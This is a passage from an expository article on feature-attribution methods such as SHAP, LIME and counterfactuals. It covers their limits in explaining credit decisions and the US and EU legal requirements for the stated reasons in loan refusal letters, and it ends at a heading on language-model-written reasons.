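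A model with two inputs has only four groups to try, but the number doubles with each further input, so a model with 20 inputs has about a million. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Software therefore avoids trying every group. Kernel SHAP tries a sample of the groups and estimates the values with a linear fit similar to LIME's. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), it assumes that the inputs are independent. Tree SHAP exploits the structure of models made of decision trees, which many lenders use.

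A developer makes a global chart by computing SHAP values for many people, dropping the plus and minus signs, and averaging the values for each input. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes how developers use the resulting ranking to decide which inputs to keep. Averaging hides effects that are large but rare. If a bankruptcy lowers a score by 100 points and 2% of applicants have one, its average effect is about 2 points against a baseline without bankruptcies. Bankruptcy would rank below an input that moves everyone's score by 5 points.

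### The same applicant against another baseline

The reference applicant in the two-fault example had a clean record. The lender could equally well have chosen one with a short history or one with high utilisation.

| Baseline | Utilisation | Short history | Points explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Short history only | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| High utilisation only | 0 | 60 | 60 |

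In the second row, the applicant and the baseline have the same short history, so history explains none of the difference between their scores, and utilisation gets all 80 points. The model is the same in both rows. The first row shows why this person scored lower than someone with a clean record, and the second shows why they scored lower than other newcomers to credit. If a lender used these importance scores to write a refusal letter, the letter would give two reasons under the first baseline and only one under the second.

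In practice the baseline is usually a sample of people, and the software averages over them. If half the sample has a clean record and half has only a short history, utilisation gets 70 points and history 20. A lender that replaces a sample of all applicants with a sample of approved ones can therefore alter many of its explanations without changing the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several baselines in common use, including all zeros, the population average and draws from the training data. They want anyone who publishes such scores to state the baseline, because the scores mean little without it.

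### Correlated inputs

When the software replaces one input and keeps the rest, it can create combinations that no real person could have. *RelShap* (2026) tested a model that took both age and life stage as inputs, with life stage fully determined by age. Kernel SHAP filled in life stage without regard to age, and 31.8% of the combinations it tried were impossible, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" stage. The model also contained a term that only these impossible combinations activated. As the researchers strengthened that term, Kernel SHAP shifted credit from age to life stage, even though the term could never affect a real person.

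The alternative is to average only over realistic combinations of inputs. If the applicant's age is set at 35, the software fills in the other inputs with values typical of 35-year-olds. Researchers call this the conditional version, and they call the one that mixes inputs freely the marginal or interventional version. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions give the same result only when the inputs are independent.

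The conditional version, which uses real combinations of inputs, can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses income and ignores rent, but a person's rent reveals their income exactly. Learning the rent is then as good as learning the income, so the conditional version divides the credit equally between them. The marginal version correctly gives rent no credit, because changing the rent never changes the score.

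For explaining what a particular model did to an applicant, the marginal version has the better claim, since an input that the model ignored cannot have caused the refusal. An auditor who wants to know whether scores follow a characteristic the model does not use directly, such as ethnicity, may learn more from the conditional one. The drawback of the marginal version is that its scores partly reflect how the model treats people who will never apply, and developers have little reason to test that. (Permutation importance has a similar weakness. If a lender shuffles income and leaves the debt-to-income ratio alone, the model can still lean on the ratio, and both inputs may look less important than they are.)

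Correlation between inputs also makes rankings change when a developer retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which carry much of the same information about default. A model built from a sequence of decision trees tends to favour whichever it uses first, and this can depend on the random seed. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income above the ratio in about half and below it in the rest. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved, and checked by computer, that if inputs are interchangeable in this way, no method can give a full ranking that both reflects each individual model and stays the same after retraining.

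Their remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times, average the SHAP values and report a tie where the data cannot separate two inputs. In their tests, this cut reversals to below 1%. The average summarizes what the data support well, but it is less suitable for explaining a refusal to an applicant. A bank uses one model, and if that model relied on income, reporting a tie would misdescribe it. The theorem also concerns global rankings, whereas a refusal letter depends on local scores.

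### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. The interviewees mostly did not mind if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales, but they expected the methods to give the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs.

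Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement in those terms by applying six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. On COMPAS, which has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The exception was a test on photographs, where LIME and Kernel SHAP mostly agreed about which regions mattered.

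In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such tools and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Habits had not improved much when Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position*. About 53% chose methods because they were easy to use or well documented and 47% because they were popular, while 29% cited rigorous research. Nearly a quarter either did not check whether their explanations were faithful or assumed that they were.

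Sarpong and Commey reply that many such disagreements arise because the methods compute different quantities, not because of errors. For example, suppose a model adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant has exactly the average income. LIME gives income a coefficient of 2, because the score would rise by 2 points with each additional thousand dollars. SHAP with an average baseline gives it zero, because the applicant's income equals the average. Both numbers are correct, but a chart that labels them both "importance" is misleading.

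This reply works for a reader who knows what each method computes, but the recipient of a letter does not, and many professionals in Krishna and colleagues' study could not say which explanation to use. Agreement between methods is therefore useful. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME on data including German Credit, treats agreement as a sign, but not proof, that an explanation does not come from the quirks of one technique. For example, LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on invented inputs, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

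The quality of an explanation can also depend on who it is about. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six explanation methods across many combinations of model, dataset and quality measure. For each method, explanation quality differed significantly by gender in roughly half or more of the combinations, including 59% for SHAP and 57% for LIME.

### What happens if the applicant changes something

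Refused applicants often want to know what would improve their score, and Shapley values are a poor guide to that. In the two-fault example, utilisation had a value of 60 against the clean baseline, but paying off the cards would raise the score by 80 points, since only the 20-point penalty for a short history would remain. Against the short-history baseline, history had a value of zero, yet a longer history would raise the score by 60 points.

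Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and also "linear", which means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual case. The theorem concerns using attribution scores to predict how the model responds to a small change in one input, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower this applicant's score. If the model could be any member of a fairly flexible family, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no rule for making that prediction from the attribution scores alone is guaranteed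 to do better than guessing.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the applicant and changes it far away. Since the score depends on the baseline, which includes distant cases, these changes can produce any score. A feature can therefore have different scores in two models that treat the applicant and everyone similar in the same way. Two models can also give income the same score even though one rewards a higher income and the other penalises it.

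Such a worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, and trained ten neural networks on each. For 20 examples per network, they moved one input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether the scores could predict whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better, probably because they only use the model's behavior near the example being explained. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

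The theorem rules out a common way of reading the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results, a conclusion that does not follow in general. The theorem does not show that SHAP computes its own quantity incorrectly, and for a linear model all these methods give the right answer.

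They recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, a lender can raise the income, run the model again and compare the results. This can take many runs if the question involves several inputs. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model reacts to any of ten pixels in a watermark takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. A question about one applicant and one or two inputs needs far fewer runs, and a credit model can complete them in moments.

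### A score of zero for the input that mattered

Bilodeau and colleagues object to using the scores for predictions about changes. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva object to the scores even as descriptions of the present case. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of the problem small enough to check by hand.

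Their example, put in lending terms, is a model with two yes-or-no inputs, home ownership and savings. It gives every homeowner a score of 1, tenants with savings 1.5 and tenants without savings −0.5. The applicant owns a home and has savings, so the score is 1. Savings cannot affect a homeowner's score, but this applicant's score would rise to 1.5 if they were a tenant. An explanation should therefore presumably name home ownership.

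The SHAP values are 0 for home ownership and 0.25 for savings. The average score over all four combinations is 0.75. If home ownership comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1. If savings come first, they raise it to 1.25, and home ownership then lowers it to 1. The two effects of home ownership, +0.25 and −0.25, average to 0. Savings add 0.5 when they come first and nothing when they come second, which averages to 0.25. These values are exact, so a better approximation method would not change them.

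A defender can answer that SHAP measures something else. Across the population, people with savings score higher on average, so knowing about the savings raises the expected score. This is a coherent meaning for 0.25, but a reader is unlikely to guess it from a chart with "savings" at the top.

Létoffé and colleagues accept Shapley's rule and blame the quantity that SHAP feeds into it, the average output when some inputs are fixed. They would replace that average with a quantity based on which inputs, at their actual values, are enough to guarantee the output. In the example, home ownership alone is enough, so savings are irrelevant. However, according to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple kinds of classifier, so a measure that always gives irrelevant inputs zero cannot always be computed efficiently.

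### The case for using them anyway

In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, objects to what he calls explainability perfectionism. He argues that a scenario in which a method misleads does not show that the method does more harm than good. In his experience, different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model, though he admits that this evidence is anecdotal. For a linear model, the SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product. For models that add up a separate curve for each input, plotting many SHAP values reproduces those curves. He also says that inputs which interact are harder to interpret.

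Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a more qualified defence. They treat an explanation as a statistic, a number that summarises a complicated function much as an average summarises a set of incomes. Very different countries can have the same average income, and people still use averages. But statisticians learn what an average does and does not imply, and Bordt and colleagues complain that research on explanations rarely discusses what explanations do and do not imply.

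*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out at least some ways in which the model might treat other people. SHAP explanations fail even this weak test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can isolate any person in a tiny region of their own, so a SHAP explanation for one person is compatible with any predictions for any finite list of others. If the depth has a known limit, the number of regions is limited too, and the explanation becomes informative.

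This result helps reconcile the critics' views with Molnar's. His favourable examples are simple models, and Günther and colleagues conjecture that local explanations can be useful in every case only when the model is already simple. They suggest publishing extra facts alongside the scores, such as how stable the model's output is under small changes to the applicant's data. They also cite work showing that a dishonest provider can make explanations of this kind look innocuous.

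In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, about three quarters of respondents said explanation methods had been at least moderately helpful. Most used them to find patterns in data, build trust or debug models, and fewer than one in ten had regulatory compliance as a goal. A developer can investigate an odd input at the top of a SHAP chart, and loses an hour if it turns out to be nothing. But evidence that the methods help developers does little to justify using them in refusal letters, because the recipients usually cannot investigate a wrong reason.

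### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that humans can follow, instead of explaining complex models after the fact. Examples are a scorecard that adds points for each answer, a short list of rules, or a sum of separate curves. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does. Günther and colleagues quote Rudin as saying that explanations added afterwards can be "misleading and often wrong".

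Researchers disagree about how much accuracy lenders and other users lose by choosing a model simple enough to interpret. Lundberg and Lee started from the premise that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, so users must trade accuracy against interpretability. Rudin denies that this trade-off is inevitable, and argues that for tables of meaningful inputs, such as credit records, a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a complex one. Neither side can settle the question for all datasets, and the answer may depend on how much effort goes into the simple model. A lender can settle it for its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same past loans. If the simple model is half a percentage point less accurate, it will make about 5,000 more errors per million applications, and the lender would have to weigh those errors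 against being able to give every refused applicant the true reasons.

Some difficulties remain even with simple models. The lasso, which produces short linear formulas by dropping inputs, may keep income and discard debt-to-income ratio, or the reverse, which is an extreme form of the instability that Caraker and colleagues describe. The model in the two-fault example is about as transparent as a model can be, and the division of blame still depended on the baseline. But with a transparent model, nobody has to accept a division. The lender can state that one fault alone takes off 40 points, the other alone takes off 20, and both together take off 100, and the applicant can work out what paying off the cards would achieve.

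### Why language models are harder

A credit model has a fixed set of columns, and a column such as credit utilisation means the same thing for every applicant. A language model's inputs are the tokens (words or parts of words) in a prompt, which change from one prompt to the next, so there is no column to shuffle across cases. A global chart of important words would also mean little, because "not" can reverse the meaning of one sentence and hardly matter in another.

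It is also unclear what removing a word should mean. A lender can replace an applicant's income with an average income, but there is no average word. Deleting a word, blanking it out and swapping it for another produce different texts, many of them ungrammatical, and the model's output for an ungrammatical sentence may not show how it used the original. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as a possible baseline for text, but this would mostly measure the effect of the wording, and users are more likely to ask about the content.

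SHAP and LIME also need a single number to explain. A credit model produces one, but a language model produces a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-word answer involves hundreds of these choices, each depending on the earlier ones. If the model advises a bank to refuse a loan, the bank wants to know why, but the model could have phrased the same advice in thousands of ways, each with its own probability.

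Trying every group of tokens is also impractical, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2<sup>1000</sup> of them. A developer can score whole paragraphs instead, which makes the calculation manageable and may be enough to show which of several documents influenced an answer. Paragraph scores cannot show how the model combined the facts within a paragraph.

Krishna and colleagues' results on text are discouraging, even though their task was much easier than explaining a language model. They used an older kind of neural network that sorted news sentences into four topics, so each explanation covered one short input and one output. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words appeared at the same rank in both explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, write that language models have no known interpretable-by-design form, so Rudin's alternative is not available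 for them. A user can ask a language model for its reasons, but the reply is more generated text and may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

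## How a decision is turned into stated reasons

Lenders in the United States usually explain a refusal in a letter with a few short phrases, such as "length of employment". To turn a score into these phrases, the lender ranks the inputs by how much they counted against the applicant, groups related ones, matches each group to a reason code, cuts the list to about four and fills in a template. Lenders have some freedom at every step, so two lenders could refuse the same person using the same model and state different reasons.

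### What the letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act leaves the details to Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains along with an official commentary. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and include the lender's name and address, a notice about discrimination and the name of the federal agency responsible for the lender. The lender must also either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

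The reasons must be specific and cover the principal grounds for the refusal. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that their score was too low. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which lists reasons that applicants would benefit from knowing, such as having moved to the area too recently, having just changed jobs or already owing too much.

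In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) identify two purposes for requiring lenders to state their reasons. Lenders should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants can use the reasons to improve their finances or correct mistakes in their records. A letter can serve one purpose better than the other.

### One refusal, two rankings

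On a scorecard, each input earns points, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and an applicant scores 45.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average of those who barely passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 10 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Account age | 15 | 35 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Recent enquiries | 20 | 30 | 10 | 28 | 8 |
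| Total | 45 | 105 | 60 | 93 | 48 |

The applicant is below average on everything, so the lender needs a rule for deciding which shortfall mattered most. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* gives two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. This person lost the most points on utilisation when compared with all applicants, but on account age when compared with those who barely passed. The order changes because people who barely passed also tend to have heavily used cards, and make up for it with older accounts.

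If the letter gives both reasons, the method affects only their order, and the rules for the notice don't prescribe an order. If it gives only one, the method determines whether the applicant is told about their card balances or the age of their accounts. With a dozen inputs, the method can also determine which ones rank in the top four. The commentary allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison, and the lender does not have to tell the applicant which method it used.

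For a scorecard that only adds points, the gaps in the table equal the Shapley values against the corresponding baseline. Credit notices therefore already had the same baseline problem as feature importance summaries, and the regulation leaves lenders to resolve it.

### From inputs to phrases

Grouping can change the ranking too. Suppose a model has four measures of late payment, each of which lowers an applicant's score by 6 points, while utilisation lowers it by 15. Ranked separately, utilisation comes first. If the lender groups the four measures, late payment comes first with 24 points. Without grouping, four versions of the same problem might also fill the letter. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) group card balance, credit limit and utilisation for another reason. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so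 replacing only one of the three values would create a record that no applicant could have.

The lender then needs a phrase for each group. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has sample forms, including a checklist of 23 reasons and a line for "other". Recent enquiries are on the checklist. For account age, the nearest entry is "limited credit experience", which may fit, depending on what the model measures. Card utilisation isn't on the checklist. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" doesn't describe it, because the scorecard in the example does not use income, and someone with a high income and one small, full credit card would lose the same points.

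A lender that ticks the nearest entry anyway does not comply. In the appendix's example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". If the right reason is missing, the lender must add it to the form or write it under "other". Earnest's alleged use of its drop-down menu would have broken this rule.

Next, the lender cuts the list. No fixed number applies, but the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also forbids leaving out any principal reason. A lender can easily follow both if three inputs account for most of the shortfall, but this is harder if a model spreads the shortfall over hundreds of inputs, because the top four may then explain only a small part of it.

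The finished letter contains little detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how much the factor counted. The sample letter for credit scoring introduces the list with "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were", but does not specify which other applicants.

Many letters contain a second, similar list. If the lender used a credit score from a reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of enquiries. Those factors explain the agency's score, but the lender may have refused for another reason, such as low income. Under the commentary, the lender must therefore still give its own reasons.

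The letter must also disclose when outside information contributed to the decision, and the applicant's rights depend on where that information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If a reporting agency supplied it, the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If it came from another outside source, the sample forms list only a right to ask what kind of information it was.

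### Models without separate points

On a scorecard, the lender can read off how many points the applicant lost on each input. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such points, so the lender has to calculate each input's share of the shortfall. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. It groups the inputs into factors that the lender can name in a letter, picks a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

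The procedure allows several reference profiles. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate it with a strong one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the pass mark. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the relevant standard is the pass mark they missed. If the lender compares the applicant with someone far above that mark, the letter may cite a weakness that many approved borrowers share.

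This is a good argument, but it does not settle which borderline applicants to compare against. Sudjianto and Burakov describe an applicant in a simulated credit bureau who had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of their available credit. When this applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had barely passed, the leading reason was the delinquency. When the sample was instead barely passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average, the leading reason was revolving credit. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons. Both samples seem to meet the commentary's description of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark.

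Shapley values can also leave an important factor out of the stated reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise an applicant's risk by 4 units only when they occur together. A delinquency adds 3 units and recent enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 units equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each, and a letter with two reasons lists the delinquency and the enquiries. But correcting the utilisation alone would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

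In this case, the lender could solve the problem by listing all four factors. With more inputs, it would need a different ranking. Ranking each factor by how much the score changes when that factor alone is corrected does not always work. Suppose a model subtracts 30 points if an applicant has had either a bankruptcy or a foreclosure, and this applicant has had both. Removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so this ranking gives both factors zero, although together they lower the score by 30 points.

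Whichever method the lender uses, the letter lists what moved the score, which may differ from what makes the applicant a risk. Sudjianto and Burakov measure the latter separately, by comparing the odds of default with and without a characteristic when the rest of the record is known. If a person's late payments and enquiries already reveal financial stress, high utilisation may add little information even though the model deducts many points for it. The letter should still list utilisation, because the commentary requires the actual reasons even where the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. It gives "age of automobile" as an example.

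### Whether lenders check their reasons

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of car lenders that had not tested whether their methods for selecting reasons picked the right ones. In some cases, the lenders' models used more than a thousand variables. Examiners told the lenders to test their methods, and the lenders responded with new policies and reports on their validation work, which the agency was still reviewing. The agency does not name the lenders or say how many there were, so the findings can't show how common the problem was.

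FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested commercial and open-source tools for explaining credit models. In their 2023 report, some tools reliably identified inputs related to a refusal, but no tool was best at every task. A lender therefore can't infer from a tool's reputation, or from its results on another model, that it will identify the right reasons for the lender's own model.

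The lender also has to decide what counts as passing the test. One established measure resets the named factors to reference values and checks how far the score moves. Another keeps only the named factors and checks whether they alone produce the result. Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures of these kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, if the applicant with a bankruptcy and a foreclosure gets a letter that names only the bankruptcy, the letter fails the resetting test because the foreclosure keeps the penalty in place. It passes the other test because the bankruptcy alone is enough to trigger the penalty. Naming both events would satisfy both measures here, which is a reason for lenders to run more than one.

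### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Circular 2023-03, first released in September 2023 (CFPB, 2024), concerned lenders that relied on the sample checklist when it did not contain their real reasons. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender thought that profession mattered because of future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop.

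The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the circulars were non-binding policy statements and the duty comes from the statute and the regulation. The rules against leaving out a principal reason or ticking the nearest entry are in the official commentary and the appendix. But lenders lost the agency's clearest explanation of how specific a reason must be when a model uses unusual data. The January 2025 examination report had also cited the 2022 circular to support the requirement that a lender be able to validate its explanation method. A lender could now dispute that requirement, although it would struggle to show that its reasons were accurate without having tested them.

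The CFPB has since changed other parts of Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, effective July 21, 2026, that removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately affected, for example, one race or sex. The law firm's summary mentions no change to the duty to give reasons, but a truthful reason may now be less useful to an applicant. Someone refused credit because of "type of occupation" can no longer use the regulation to argue that the criterion has unequal effects, although state law may still help. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the changes on October 29.

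The advocacy group Better Markets complained in November that AI guidance from the OCC, a federal bank regulator, does not address the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Some states are adding their own requirements. Starting January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show refused customers the data that the AI used, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

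### A right to understand and challenge

European law requires a fuller explanation than the American letter provides. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. She asked how the firm had reached that result. The dispute went to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on February 27, 2025 in case C-203/22 (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

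The court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles a person to an explanation of the particular automated decision about them. The company must explain in plain terms how it reached the result and what part the person's data played. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this standard, because few people could follow either. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A phrase such as "length of residence" would probably fall short, since it names the data without explaining how the company used it.

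The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a company can't avoid it merely by buying the score from someone else. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender gives the score a determining role. A newer consumer credit directive sets a lower threshold. Since November 20, 2026, borrowers can ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision if the lender's assessment involves any automated processing of personal data.

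Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people whom a decision seriously and adversely affects ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right suits cases where a person made the final decision with a model's help. The Act as adopted in 2024 set Article 86 to apply from August 2, 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems.

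India's central bank also requires lenders to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan application, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### What would have changed the outcome

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court suggested that a company might tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised in a 2018 paper. An example is "If your income had been £5,000 higher, we would have approved the loan."

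The software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces the desired result. In Wachter and colleagues' version, it searches for an altered applicant $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here $x$ is the real applicant, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the score needed for approval. The first term penalises results that miss that score. The second divides the change in each input $k$ by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, a measure of how much that input typically varies between people, and adds up the results. The division is there so that a change of one dollar doesn't count the same as a change of one year. The weight $\lambda$ sets how closely the altered applicant's score has to match $y'$, and the software raises it until the match is close enough.

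Suppose that utilisation can earn at most 50 points. The applicant with 45 points would then gain 40 by paying off the cards, for a total of 85, still 5 short of the pass mark. A period without new credit applications might raise the enquiries score from 20 to 25 and make up the difference. The applicant could act on the advice "Pay off your cards and make no new applications for a few months", but neither ranking of reasons would have shown that both steps were needed.

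The counterfactual omits account age, which was the leading reason in the comparison with people who barely passed. A lender that sent only the counterfactual could therefore leave out a principal reason, which Regulation B forbids. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the related point that a counterfactual need not reflect how the model works internally. An applicant may be correctly told that a change would have led to approval and still not know which factors counted against them.

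There are usually many possible counterfactuals for one refusal, and the formula selects among them using a distance measure that has little to do with a person's circumstances. The result might be a counterfactual in which the applicant is three years older. A lender can exclude inputs that nobody can change and weight the others by how hard they are to change, but it then has to guess whether this applicant would find it easier to earn more or borrow less. Changing one input can also change others. For example, someone who takes out a new loan to clear their credit cards will have lower utilisation and one more credit enquiry.

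The advice can also become outdated. If the lender retrains its model while the applicant spends six months paying off debt, the new model may require something different. *ElliCE* (2026) addresses this by looking for changes that would succeed under a whole set of models that fit the data about equally well. Such changes are likely to be larger than the current model requires. Lenders also worry that precise advice shows people how to game the model. This matters most for inputs that someone can alter without becoming a better risk, and less for inputs such as card balances, because paying those off also reduces the person's debts.

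Some true reasons for a refusal are things an applicant can't change, such as a past bankruptcy or the age of an account, or is unlikely to change for a car loan, such as their profession. These reasons still belong in the letter. The bankruptcy may be someone else's, recorded in the wrong file, and the applicant can only dispute it if they know that it counted. A reason about occupation may also alert the applicant or their lawyer to discrimination. Counterfactuals are better suited to planning the next application, so a letter would ideally include the principal reasons and at least one realistic route to approval.

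### When a person makes the decision

A model's score often goes to an employee who can overrule it, and a form for that employee has to record different things from a form for decisions made by the score alone. Under the CFPB's commentary, the stated reasons must come from whichever stage refused the applicant.

| How the refusal happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the scoring stage | The factors in the score |
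| The applicant passed the scoring stage, but a reviewer refused | The factors the reviewer considered, even if the score also included them |
| The score fell in a grey band, and a reviewer then refused | Both the score and the review |
| An automatic rule applied | The specific factor in that rule |

If an applicant's score was good enough but an underwriter refused the loan because of an unstable work history, the lender can't give the model's lowest-scoring inputs as the reasons in the letter. A lender that refuses someone under an automatic rule like Earnest's green-card requirement would have to give the applicant's immigration status as the reason. Whoever prepares the letter therefore needs a record of the step at which each application failed, which a list of feature contributions does not include.

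*Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, 2020 guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, how the organisation kept it fair, how safe and accurate the system is, and what effects the decision may have. It also covers the reviewer's role, and calls for organisations to train the staff who use a model's output so that they understand its limits and can apply it to the person the decision concerns.

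A reviewer's form that followed both the commentary and the British guidance would record the model's score and suggested reasons, the facts the reviewer considered, whether the reviewer departed from the model and why, and whom the applicant can ask for another review. The reviewer should complete the form when making the decision, because someone who reconstructs the reasons a week later may just copy the model's list. The form also needs a free-text box, since a fixed menu can force a reviewer to choose a false reason. But free text is harder to check in bulk. If one underwriter writes "income" for every refusal, the lender will notice only if someone reads the entries.

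## Reasons written by language models

A lender can have a language model write the free-text reasons that an underwriter would otherwise type. In some systems, a separate scoring model makes the decision and the language model only turns that model's feature scores into prose, which an auditor can compare with the scores. In other systems, the language model reads the application, decides or recommends, and explains its own output. An auditor of these systems has no table of scores to compare with the explanation, and has to run experiments to find out what influenced the decision.

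### Turning scores into prose

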